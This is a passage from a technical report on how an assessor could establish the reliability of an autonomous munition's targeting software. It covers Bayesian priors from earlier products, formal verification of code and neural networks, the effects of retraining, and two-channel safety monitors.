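Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume every imperfect product has the same known probability of failure on demand. Their more general model instead uses the share of products that are imperfect but still pass the n demands. If the assessor states only one belief about this share and one about the share of perfect products, a clean record weakens the conclusion. In one example, doubt about the process rises from 5% to 5.7% after ten products succeed.

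A clean record is evidence against processes that often produce unreliable products. Under the worst prior, the only process that never produces unreliable products is one where slightly less than 90% of the products are perfect and the rest are imperfect but good enough to pass. Each further success makes this process more likely, even though the process does not meet the 90% claim.

To avoid this, the assessor needs a second belief about the share of perfect products and a firm upper limit on the share that are imperfect but pass. If that limit is 6%, ten clean products reduce the doubt from 5% to 3.5%, and fifty reduce it to 0.8%. If the limit is almost 10%, ten clean products increase the doubt to 5.2%. Altogether the assessor must supply seven numbers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a regulator and an operator could negotiate them one by one, which would at least show where they disagree.

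### Weapons as a population

Zhao and colleagues consider fifty comparable earlier products unlikely even in civil industry, and a weapons manufacturer might have only three. In the simplified example, three products with 10,000 failure-free demands each reduce the doubt from 5% to 3.9%. If the three were munitions with only 2,000 failure-free encounters each, and an imperfect one had a pfd of 1 in 10,000, the doubt would drop only to 4.8%, because a munition with that pfd would complete 2,000 encounters without failing 82% of the time.

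The products must also come from the same process. The most convincing case would be a product line built by one company with the same team, methods and tools, under similar budgets and deadlines. Weapons programmes often run for many years, and in that time the main contractor may change, engineers may leave and new tools may replace old ones. An assessor can get a larger population by including every weapon developed to the same standard, but then has to explain why a new supplier should be as good as the others.

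Selection can make the development process look better than it was. A list of weapons in service leaves out those the army cancelled because they performed badly in trials. Zhao and colleagues warn of such accidental bias in general, and secrecy makes it harder to detect for weapons. The model also assumes that all the products have passed the same number of demands. If the numbers differ, an assessor can use the lowest for all the products or leave out the product with the shortest record.

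Reused components are a better source of prior evidence. Zhao and colleagues point out that their model also applies to one product used in many similar environments, such as a safety component installed in many industrial plants. The code that keeps the munition inside its permitted area might run unchanged on twenty types of drone. If each type has a long and well-recorded history, these count as twenty members of a population instead of one. The new munition must be typical of that population, with similar navigation data and ways of defining the area.

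### What learned perception removes

Many of the activities that DO-178C requires make little sense for a neural network. Its code mostly repeats a few kinds of arithmetic on millions of learned numbers, so a handful of images may be enough to execute every statement. The tests would then meet the coverage target without showing whether the network can tell a tank from a tractor. Developers also cannot trace an individual learned number to a requirement, though they can trace a line of code in the abort logic.

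In aviation, a joint committee of the standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on machine learning since 2019. Its gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, was meant to establish how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" to certify AI.

Learned perception also undermines the population model. If every classifier makes some errors, the share of perfect products is zero, and counting earlier successes cannot raise it. The general model yields useful results only if the assessor can put a low limit on the share of products that are imperfect but good enough to pass their tests, which is impossible when every product that passes is imperfect.

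An assessor could instead ask how often the process produces classifiers that meet the engineering goal of 1 in 1,000,000, but each earlier classifier would need about three million failure-free encounters to count as a success, and ten would need about thirty million in total.

### Guidance for machine-learning development

Several organisations have written guidance for developing machine-learning systems. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, issued a second version of its concept paper in 2024, which covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not more advanced automation. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, guides developers through building a safety argument in six stages, from defining what the component must do to deploying it. The British Ministry of Defence issued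 JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in 2024.

The joint aviation committee is preparing a full process standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. In August 2025, a presentation by SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, whereas EUROCAE's working group page had listed 31 December 2026. An assessor should confirm which version is in force before relying on it. Even if the committee met the earlier target, the standard would be only a few months old in October 2026.

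In this kind of guidance, data serves much of the purpose that written requirements serve in conventional software. Developers have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and keep the test data separate from the training data. Records of this work can help the munition's assessor considerably. They may show, for instance, that near-identical images of the same tank ended up in both sets, or that no test image was taken in fog. Good records can justify more trust in a test result and less doubt about independence, but they do not show how often classifiers developed this way meet a goal of 1 in 1,000,000.

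To learn that, an assessor would need failure records from a population of fielded systems whose developers followed the guidance. Daniels found no such public data for DO-178B after 22 years, and the machine-learning guidance is much newer. Cars with learned perception cover enormous distances, but they are a poor substitute because a million cars running the same network count as one product, or at most as one product in many environments. In most of these cars, a driver also corrects mistakes, and manufacturers update the software.

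A contractor's earlier classifiers may also soon stop being good evidence about its next one, for example if the contractor switches to a new type of network or starts from a different pretrained model. The assessor would then have to show that the change did not affect reliability, which would require testing the new classifier anyway.

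## Formal verification of components

A formal proof is evidence about the program itself, unlike process evidence, which concerns how people wrote it. A proof also covers every input, while tests try only some. For the rule that keeps the munition inside its permitted area, engineers might prove that the code sends the abort command whenever the reported position is outside that area.

The proof applies to a mathematical model of the code and assumes that the processor executes instructions as its manual describes, that no other program overwrites the area's coordinates, and that the reported position is accurate. If jamming shifts the reported position by two kilometres, the code will still behave as the engineers proved, but the munition may attack something outside its area.

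### Adding up the doubts

An assessor can turn a proof into a prior by listing the ways the component could still fail. The percentages below are illustrative.

| What could be wrong | Example for the area rule | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The proved property ignores a no-strike zone inside the area | 5% |
| Assumption about hardware or environment | A jammed receiver reports a false position | 3% |
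| Proof tool | The tool accepts an invalid step | 1% |
| Integration | The munition carries a different version of the code from the one proved | 1% |

The chance that at least one of several things is wrong is never greater than the sum of their separate chances of being wrong. The sum here is 10%, so the probability of perfection is at least 90%. This holds even if the doubts are related, which is useful because engineers who misunderstand a requirement may also misjudge the environment. If the doubts were independent, the probability would be 90.3%, only 0.3 percentage points above the cautious bound.

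If this 90% confidence were justified for the whole lethal autonomous function, the munition's test would shrink to about a quarter of its classical length. Raising the doubt about the specification from 5% to 15% would roughly double the length of the shortened test.

Adding up the doubts is safe only if the list of doubts is complete. Doubts also add up across components. If three components each have a separate doubt of 10%, the probability that all three are perfect is guaranteed only to be at least 70%. A doubt they share, such as one about a common proof tool, counts once. If nobody can argue that a component is perfect, its doubt is 100%, and the guaranteed probability for the whole function is zero.

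Strigini and Povyakalo note that 90% confidence in handling 10,000 demands without failure normally requires a probability of failure on demand of about 1 in 100,000, but a 90% probability that the program has no faults gives at least the same confidence. They expect regulators also to ask how often the program would fail if it did have faults, which can be estimated from testing but not from a proof.

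### seL4 and the unmanned helicopter

The best-known formally verified program of this kind is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. Machine-checked proofs for Arm, RISC-V and Intel processors show that seL4 behaves as its specification requires, which rules out common errors such as buffer overflows, and that it enforces the boundaries between programs.

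The seL4 proofs rest on assumptions about handwritten assembly code, start-up code, the hardware, and devices that access memory directly. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, faults may remain in the assembly and start-up code and in the code that manages caches and address translation, all of which people have reviewed by hand. The proofs also used to rely on the compiler being correct. On some processors, a tool now proves that the compiled program matches the source code if developers use the right compiler settings. This leaves a smaller doubt about integration, because someone could build the kernel with the wrong settings.

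DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Researchers first worked on a small quadcopter. According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the quadcopter's flight controller ran another verified operating system, while seL4 ran on a second computer, where it separated critical code, such as communication with the ground, from less critical code running under Linux.

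Engineers then applied the same methods to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a cyberattack on the helicopter during a flight in Arizona in February 2017. Rogue camera software and a virus planted during maintenance took over some subsystems, but the helicopter continued to fly safely. The proof covered the separation between programs, which held, but not the camera software.

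In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher concludes that systems built with formal methods could be significantly more secure than was then normal. DARPA (2025) also reports that the simulated attacks identified weaknesses and vulnerabilities. An assessor would want to know whether each one was in the proved code or in the code next to it. A few attack exercises cannot establish a failure rate, because the attackers chose what to try instead of drawing attacks from an operational profile.

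On the munition, seL4 could prevent a corrupted camera program from rewriting the permitted area, but it could not prevent the classifier from reporting a school bus as a tank, because the classifier is allowed to send reports and the kernel cannot check whether they are true.

### Bugs found in verified software

Two studies searched systematically for bugs in software that had been proved correct. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) compiled randomly generated programs with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without a warning.

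One of these compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Six of its wrong-code bugs were in the front end, which the proof did not yet cover. Two more came from the formal description of the target processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The testers found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's proved optimisation stages, but found some in the optimisation stages of every other compiler. The developers later extended the proof to more of the front end, and testing that used about six years of processor time then found no more wrong-code bugs.

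Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that coordinate several computers and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the proved protocols, despite months of searching.

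In both studies, the proofs held up well, and the problems were at the boundaries of what had been proved. This supports assigning little doubt to the proved code but makes the 10% total look optimistic for a new system. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these boundaries that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. That would leave three bugs across three systems, or one per system on average. If bugs occur independently, the probability that a system has none left is about 37%. With a prior that low, the munition would need about 35,000 clean encounters, more than the classical test requires.

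The 37% figure is only a rough guide. The three systems were research prototypes and far more complicated than a rule about a permitted area, and many of their bugs might not matter for safety. But Fonseca and colleagues designed their tests after seeing the bugs, so the tests would probably catch a smaller share of new bugs. An assessor who wants to claim 90% should at least show that a separate team has tested the connections between proved and unproved code, and that the component is small enough for people to check its specification thoroughly.

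Assumptions about the physical world need the same attention. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for capturing space debris, for which engineers had written 20 formal requirements. The arm seemed to meet these requirements in simulation, but tests on a physical arm revealed limitations that had not appeared in simulation.

### How a verifier handles a neural network

A neural network is a short program, so engineers can try to prove properties of it. They usually try to prove that the output has some property for every input in a given region. A verifier cannot test every input, so it calculates limits on each neuron's output and carries them forward through the network.

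Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, each between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron outputs x − y and another outputs y − x, with any negative result replaced by zero. The score for "tractor" exceeds the score for "tank" by 0.3 minus the sum of the two outputs. Each output lies between 0 and 0.2, so the simplest calculation puts this margin between −0.1 and 0.3, which does not rule out a switch to "tank".

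The calculation is too pessimistic because the two neurons can never both be active. The verifier can split the problem into two cases. If x is at least as large as y, the neuron for y − x outputs zero and the lead is at least 0.1. If y is larger, the other neuron outputs zero and the lead is again at least 0.1. This proves that the label is "tractor" throughout the region.

Each additional neuron that a verifier has to split can double the number of cases it must check, and real networks may need a great many splits. The verifier may therefore run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample.

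### ACAS Xu, a favourable case

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. For years, researchers have used an experimental version with 45 small neural networks as a test case. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs describing the two aircraft, such as their speeds and the distance between them. It scores each of five possible pieces of advice, for example "turn left" or "clear of conflict".

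Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write down what the network must never do. If another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, for instance, the advice must not be "clear of conflict". The first study of these networks defined ten such properties. Some of its checks took days, and some never finished.

An annual competition now measures progress in verifying these and other networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools resolved all 186 ACAS Xu test cases, with a limit of about two minutes for each. The tested property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Even proofs of all ten properties would rule out only ten kinds of bad advice, so a claim of perfection would also need an argument that no other kind matters.

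Some learned parts of a weapon might be similarly favourable for verification. Another set of questions in the competition concerned a small network that keeps a simulated quadcopter stable, and two tools answered all 80. A similar network could steer a munition. How far the proof applied to the real aircraft would depend on how well the simulation matched it, and the competition's simulation was itself a neural network trained to imitate a quadcopter.

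### The scale reached by 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) states that neural network verification "remains an open problem". The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of questions. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 questions in total. The table gives the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on seven of the sets.

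| Task | Questions | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photographs, large network (VGG16) | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Object detection, small YOLO network | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Indoor objects, slight camera movement | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs, deliberately hard cases | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

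Verifiers have proved properties of VGG16, which has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, so size alone no longer prevents a proof. However, some of the 18 questions about VGG16 allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers had two or three layers and labelled about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The questions about them also left out images for which an attack had already found a counterexample.

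The YOLO result is the closest to the munition's task, because YOLO is a family of object detectors. The network was a much smaller version that worked on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property required at least one of its detections to keep identifying the same object when the pixels changed slightly. For the munition, this would help to show that it does not stop detecting a tank. It would not rule out a wrong attack, because the property would still hold if the network also reported a second tank that was not there.

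Traffic signs are simpler than military vehicles and designed to be easy to recognise. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, and the winner found counterexamples to 36. These networks used heavily simplified arithmetic to save power, so other networks might do better.

Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. One had 955 such answers, largely because of a late programming error. α,β-CROWN had one and solved 3,164 questions. The second-place tool had none, although its developers had an AI system, Claude Code, write it over two months.

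One error in more than 3,000 doesn't by itself justify the 1% doubt about the proof tool, because the organisers generally don't know the right answer and can expose a false proof only if someone supplies a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool that came tenth overall reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. Nobody produced a counterexample, but the set's designers warn that it may not expose unsound tools. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

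Rounding is a smaller source of doubt. Many verifiers model a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results, and different chips and software may round differently. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that rounding can change a case very close to the boundary from valid to invalid. The munition's developers would have to show that the network on its onboard chip behaves like the one they verified.

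### Stable labels and correct labels

Most of these image questions concern local robustness. The verifier starts with one image and a radius, such as 2/255, which lets each pixel get lighter or darker by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. It then tries to prove that the label stays the same for every image within that radius.

Such a proof shows that the label is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier labels a picture of a tractor "tank", a verifier may well prove that it will give every slightly different picture the same label. Researchers therefore also report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and whose labels a verifier has proved stable. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for networks trained specifically to be easy to certify.

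| Images and permitted change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | 41.2% | 27.8% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as lorries and frogs. Even with the smaller permitted change, a third of the test images have no certificate of a correct label. Training for a change of 8 levels also made the network much less accurate on ordinary images. These figures are far from 1 in 10,000, although an error on these collections is not the same as a wrong attack.

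Certified accuracy can be measured only on images that people have labelled, which excludes the new images a munition captures in use. The munition's computer could in principle check before an attack that its label for each new image is stable, but a wrong label can also be stable and would pass the check.

The proved regions are also very small. In the set with camera movements, the camera moved by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, and the winning tool still found counterexamples in 6 of 100 cases. A munition's camera moves much further between two frames. Fog, dust or a different time of day would change most pixels by more than 2 levels. Proofs around 10,000 test images might therefore cover almost none of the images in the next campaign.

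Let C be the share of encounters in which every image falls in a region where the label is stable and correct. The proofs guarantee only that the classifier's error rate is at most 1 − C, so C would have to be at least 99.99% to reach the required bound this way. Nobody knows how to measure C for a battlefield.

A proof that covered all possible images would need a definition of a valid target in terms of pixels, and no such definition exists. Researchers have tried to get around this with a second neural network that generates images. In one of the competition's sets, a generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks that another network estimates the distance correctly for a range of images. The winning tool proved 8 of 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. Even a complete set of proofs would apply only to images that the generator can draw, so it would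 not cover tanks under netting if the generator had never learned to draw them.

### From robustness to a failure probability

Some researchers have tried to calculate a failure probability from robustness results. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. For each cell they estimate how often inputs from it occur in use, w, and what share of the inputs in it the classifier gets wrong, u. The estimated probability of misclassifying a random input is then

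w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + …

with one term for every cell.

This correctly combines robustness with the operational profile, but each cell must be so small that all its inputs have the same correct label, and someone must know that label. The estimates of w must also come from data that represent actual use. Images have too many cells to check them all. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and dividing the range of each in half gives more than 10⁹²⁴ cells, so assessors have to work with a sample of them or a compressed description of the images. Zhao, Huang and colleagues demonstrated the method on simplified cases and acknowledged the lack of labelled data and the problem of scale.

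For the munition, the cells without data would dominate the result. Suppose 0.1% of encounters fall in cells for which nobody has a labelled image. If the assessor assumes the worst about these cells, they add 1 in 1,000 to the estimate, which is ten times the required bound. Assuming instead that they resemble their neighbours would lower the estimate, but conservative Bayesian inference is meant to exclude that kind of unsupported belief.

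Two tools in the competition test random inputs from a region and use the results to state limits that hold with high probability. This method works for larger networks than exact proof does. However, the probability refers to inputs that the tool drew at random near a chosen image. The vehicles an army meets are not sampled this way, so the probability cannot stand in for the munition's pfd or for a prior confidence that its classifier has met the goal of 1 in 1,000,000.

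## Evidence from earlier model versions

The munition's developers will probably retrain its classifier before long, whether because they get new images, because the opponent changes its camouflage, or because of a wrong attack in a test. If version A has completed thousands of encounters without a wrong attack, the army will want some of that record to count towards its replacement, version B. The section on service history used φ, the confidence in improvement, for a move from steppe to villages. Here the environment stays the same and the software changes.

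### Using the old record as the new prior

The simplest method is to base the new version's prior on the old version's results, with added uncertainty. Griffiths and Thompson (2014), in *A Bayesian Approach to Army Reliability Evaluations*, did this as US Army evaluators for a missile whose only change was a new payload. The old missile had succeeded in 116 of 124 trials. They chose a Beta distribution that peaked at the same success rate but had ten times the variance, because the Army had not yet tested the payload. Their prior was equivalent to starting from a flat prior and observing about 16 trials, so about eight old trials counted as one new trial.

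The factor of ten was a judgement. Griffiths and Thompson listed issues they still had to work out, including repairs between tests and guidelines against using data from systems that are too dissimilar.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves that using the old system's distribution as the new system's prior can be too optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be no worse. Suppose the old system, A, was equally likely to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100. If the new system, B, has the same prior, 1,000 encounters without a failure make the assessor more than 99.99% confident that B has the lower pfd, because a system with a pfd of 1 in 100 would almost never complete 1,000 encounters without failing.

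But the update may have improved a bad version to a pfd of 1 in 10,000 and left a good one unchanged. B is then no worse than A in either case. In the bad case, the update would have removed the frequent failures that a short test can detect and left the rare ones. That B would pass the same test nine times in ten, so the assessor can be only 52% confident that B is the good kind.

### Two beliefs about improvement

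An assessor might believe that new-style classifiers are usually better than old-style ones, for example because the contractor has adopted better training methods. If one classifier of each kind were picked at random, the new one would be no worse 95% of the time. A stronger belief is that the new version, B, has a 95% chance of being no worse than the old version, A, however good A was. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, call this stronger belief unconditional improvement.

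The weaker belief still allows the suspicious prior from the steppe example, in which B is inadequate whenever A is superb. Unconditional improvement excludes this prior because B must have the same 95% chance even if A is superb.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues worked out what happens under unconditional improvement when A's clean record grows without limit. In the worst case, A only just meets the engineering goal, ε. With probability φ, B is no worse than A, so it also has a pfd of ε at worst. With probability 1 − φ it is worse, and the least favourable value is just above the required bound, p, where B is most likely to survive its own tests. After n failure-free encounters by B itself, the guaranteed confidence that B meets the bound is

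φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

If B has no tests of its own, n is zero and the formula gives φ, the belief that B is no worse than A. No number of past successes by A can raise the starting confidence above φ. Those successes are evidence of how good A was, but under unconditional improvement, B's chance of being no worse does not depend on how good A was. Salako and colleagues had already shown that A's successes leave φ unchanged in this case.

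For the munition, with p at 1 in 10,000 and ε at 1 in 1,000,000, B needs about 15,700 failure-free encounters to reach 95% confidence if φ is 0.8, about 7,550 if φ is 0.9, and none if φ is 0.95.

The single-system formula gives the same numbers for θ, because φ has only replaced θ. A's record therefore helps only if the assessor is more confident in the improvement than in B meeting its goal. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues expect this to be common. Experience suggests that an extra safety channel rarely makes a system less safe, whereas machine-learning systems quite often fail more than their developers would like.

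Any real record is finite, so whether B's tests can be skipped depends on how long A's record is. Suppose θ is 0.9 for both versions and φ is 0.96. One prior that fits these beliefs gives a 6% probability that both versions narrowly miss the bound, and only testing can reduce it. Under that prior, A needs about 19,000 clean encounters before confidence in an untested B reaches 95%, and the worst prior may require more. Confidence in B could reach 95% with 7,550 clean encounters of its own, so A's record would save work only if the army already had it.

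In the doctoral thesis *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024) studied unconditional improvement at greater length and found that it gives less pessimistic results in a broad range of practical situations. Those results make unconditional improvement tempting to assume, but Salako and colleagues warn that choosing a form of belief because it gives the best result is "an unethical and dangerous practice".

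### If version A may have been perfect

Some parts of the munition might have no faults, and for these an old record can support a different kind of claim. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, combine prior confidence that a design is fault-free, the record of operation before the change, and confidence that the change did no harm. They use these to predict a long period of operation without an accident, whereas the 2022 result concerned a bound on the pfd. They find that the old record can contribute substantially while the new version has little experience of its own. The old record's contribution depends on how strongly analysis shows that the change was harmless, and the benefit is limited.

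The munition's abort logic shows why it matters whether code is fault-free. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the old code is fault-free and 95% confident that a change left it no worse. If both beliefs are right, the new code is also fault-free. The chance that either is wrong is at most 15%, so the new code has at least an 85% probability of being fault-free before it has run. After any number of encounters without failure, the probability that it will complete the same number again without failure is at least 96%.

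Littlewood and colleagues showed in 2020 that the possibility that an old system is perfect can greatly affect conservative claims about its replacement. In their example, an assessor is 99% confident that the old system's pfd is no worse than 1 in 1,000, and 90% confident that the new system is no worse than the old. In the worst case, the new system's expected pfd never drops below 1 in 1,000, however many tests it passes. If the assessor can also give the old system a 50% chance of being perfect, 10,000 tests without failure lower the worst-case expected pfd to about 1 in 27,000, and further tests keep lowering it.

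This works only if both versions might be fault-free, so the lower limit applies again to a classifier that is known to make errors. The results on fault-freeness can therefore make it easier to update the abort logic or the area rule, but they help little with updating the classifier.

### Changes that cannot add wrong attacks

The best reason for a high φ is a design in which B can fail only where A would also have failed. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor that can trigger the safety action by itself. If the munition's developers add a second check that can only stop an attack, every wrong attack by B is one that A would also have made, so B's pfd cannot be higher than A's. Some doubt remains because the new check could interfere with the rest of the software, for example by slowing down the processor. Salako and colleagues would base the size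 of this doubt on how often added safety features have made systems less safe in the past.

A localised repair can also support a fairly high φ. If engineers correct one faulty abort rule and change nothing else, B will probably be better than A, however good A was. However, according to Salako and colleagues, φ is limited by how often past repairs reduced reliability in systems with similar complexity and change-approval procedures.

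Developers can sometimes update a learned component in this way too. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method that keeps one existing answer model and adds only the option not to answer, with a threshold set to limit the loss of correct answers.

 

The munition could keep classifier A and attack only when a newly trained network agrees with it. This combined version, B, would miss every tank that A missed, and probably more. A munition that holds fire also flies on and meets more objects, so wrong attacks per flight could rise even though the pfd per encounter did not.

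### What retraining breaks

Replacing classifier A with a retrained classifier, B, gives no such guarantee. Retraining can adjust all the learned numbers in a network at once, so B may respond differently to any image, including images unrelated to the reason for the update. A negative flip is an image that the old model labelled correctly and the new one labels wrongly, a term that Yan and colleagues formalised in 2021.

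Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, counted negative flips, which are images that an old model labelled correctly and a new model mislabelled. They used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals. Their old model mislabelled 25.6% of the test images. In one comparison, the new model mislabelled 22.3% of images from the same categories, but 6.1% of the images were negative flips. Given the fall in total errors, the new model must have corrected about 9.4% of the images, so it introduced roughly two errors for every three it corrected.

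In another comparison, the new model had more categories to learn and did worse on the old ones, with 9.2% negative flips. Ricci and colleagues' training method for preventing such flips reduced them to about 6%.

A negative flip shows that B's errors are not a subset of A's, so the assessor has to measure φ and cannot derive it from the design. It does not show that B is worse overall, and it is not necessarily a wrong attack, since confusing two types of enemy tank would be harmless. φ also depends on the operational profile. If the images that only the better model got wrong were twice as common in the next campaign, and those that only the old model got wrong were as common as before, the better model would make more errors than the old one.

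Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates of openly available language models to see whether any signal could predict which cases an update would break. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed between 10 and 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. None of the signals they tested predicted such losses reliably across all tasks and updates, and the old model's uncertainty explained only some of the losses. Language models are very different from target classifiers, but the result is a reason not to limit B's tests to images that A found difficult. Ricci and colleagues also note that negative flips can affect images the model classifies with high confidence, so a strict threshold for attack may not stop them.

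Two versions with the same average accuracy can also behave differently under new conditions. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification. Networks that differ only in the random numbers used in training can perform equally well on ordinary test images but quite differently on altered ones.

Shaya's two radar networks were also almost equally accurate on full images, but their accuracy differed when they were given only the background. Equal performance by A and B on the test range is therefore weak evidence that B will be no worse than A in another theatre.

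### A record of past releases

For a retrained classifier, φ has to come from what happened after earlier retraining. The newest work on the method, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), does not yet supply this evidence. It names retraining as a change that makes old evidence uncertain, but it analyses a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer and leaves software updates to future work. It sets φ at 0.9 because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving in its example, compared with 14% in winter. Those percentages support a belief that summer is safer, but they do not justify choosing 0.9 over 0.8.

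To justify φ for the munition, its developer would need to publish, for each operating condition, the share of past releases that made more wrong attacks than the version they replaced. Missed tanks need a separate count, because retraining the classifier to find more tanks under netting may also make the munition more likely to attack tractors under tarpaulins. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues similarly argue that a change that improves a car's performance need not improve its safety.

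The table shows what such a record might look like for 20 past releases. The numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that A has an unlimited clean record in each condition.

| Condition | Releases worse than their predecessor | φ | Clean encounters B needs for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 1 of 20 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Daylight | 1 of 20 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Night | 3 of 20 | 0.85 | 12,200 |
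| Fog | 6 of 20 | 0.7 | 21,200 |

The overall figure would let B go into service untested, although nearly a third of past releases had become worse in fog.

Twenty releases is also a small sample. An assessor who starts with a uniform prior on the share of releases that are no worse needs 8 releases, none of them worse, to reach a φ of 0.9, and 18 to reach 0.95. That prior is itself unsupported. A classical calculation requires 29 releases, none of them worse, for 95% confidence that at most 10% of releases are worse.

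The developer must also be able to tell which of two releases was worse. If both have a pfd of about 1 in 10,000, each will make about three wrong attacks in 30,000 encounters, which is too few to rank them. A more efficient method is to run both versions on the same recorded encounters and count those in which only one would have attacked wrongly. The recordings should include many decoys and civilian vehicles, and neither version should have been trained on these recordings.

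Even a good record of this kind may support only the weaker belief about improvement. If each retraining were a fresh draw from the same process, a new release would be better than its predecessor half the time on average. But if A was the best of ten releases, the next one would have only a 1 in 11 chance of beating it. An army is most likely to want to reuse the record of an unusually good version, which is also the hardest to match. To claim unconditional improvement, the developer would have to show that releases following very good versions were no more likely than other releases to be worse than their predecessors.

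Doubts can also accumulate over several updates. If the army tests version A at length and then accepts five updates, each with a φ of 0.95, the doubts may add up to 25%. The fifth update would then need about 18,600 clean encounters of its own, even though each update seemed to need none when considered separately.

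## Placing the claim on a simple verified monitor

An assessor would have less to re-examine after each retraining if the munition's safety depended less on its classifier. Engineers can reduce that dependence by adding a second, much simpler program that can stop an attack. Channel A, the complex one, contains the classifier, the selection rules and the guidance, and proposes an engagement. Channel B, the simple monitor, checks the proposal against a few fixed limits and blocks any attack that would break one.

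*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) starts from a similar arrangement at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B. The station's main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for a plausible claim of perfection, and had to achieve a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000. A much simpler backup uses no software, and either system can shut down the reactor by itself.

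### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

Let pfd_A be the probability that channel A proposes a wrong attack in a randomly chosen encounter, and pnp_B the probability that the monitor is not perfect. Suppose for now that every wrong attack would break one of the monitor's limits. Littlewood and Rushby prove that

system pfd ≤ pfd_A × pnp_B.

A wrong attack happens only if A proposes it and the monitor, B, lets it through. A perfect monitor lets none through, so a wrong attack can happen only if B is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does, so the system pfd is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.

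Multiplying the two probabilities is valid because whether monitor B is imperfect doesn't vary between encounters. Learning that it has a fault doesn't change the probability that A will fail in a given encounter. If A proposes one wrong attack in 100 encounters and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound is 1 in 100,000.

Two pfds cannot be multiplied in this way, because both channels tend to fail in the same difficult encounters. Suppose 10% of encounters take place in fog, where each of two classifiers fails 10% of the time, and neither fails in clear weather. Each has a pfd of 1 in 100, so the product is 1 in 10,000. But even if their failures in fog are independent, both fail together in 1 encounter in 1,000, which is ten times the product. To correct the product, an assessor would need to know how closely the difficulty of an encounter for one channel matches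 its difficulty for the other, which is very hard to measure.

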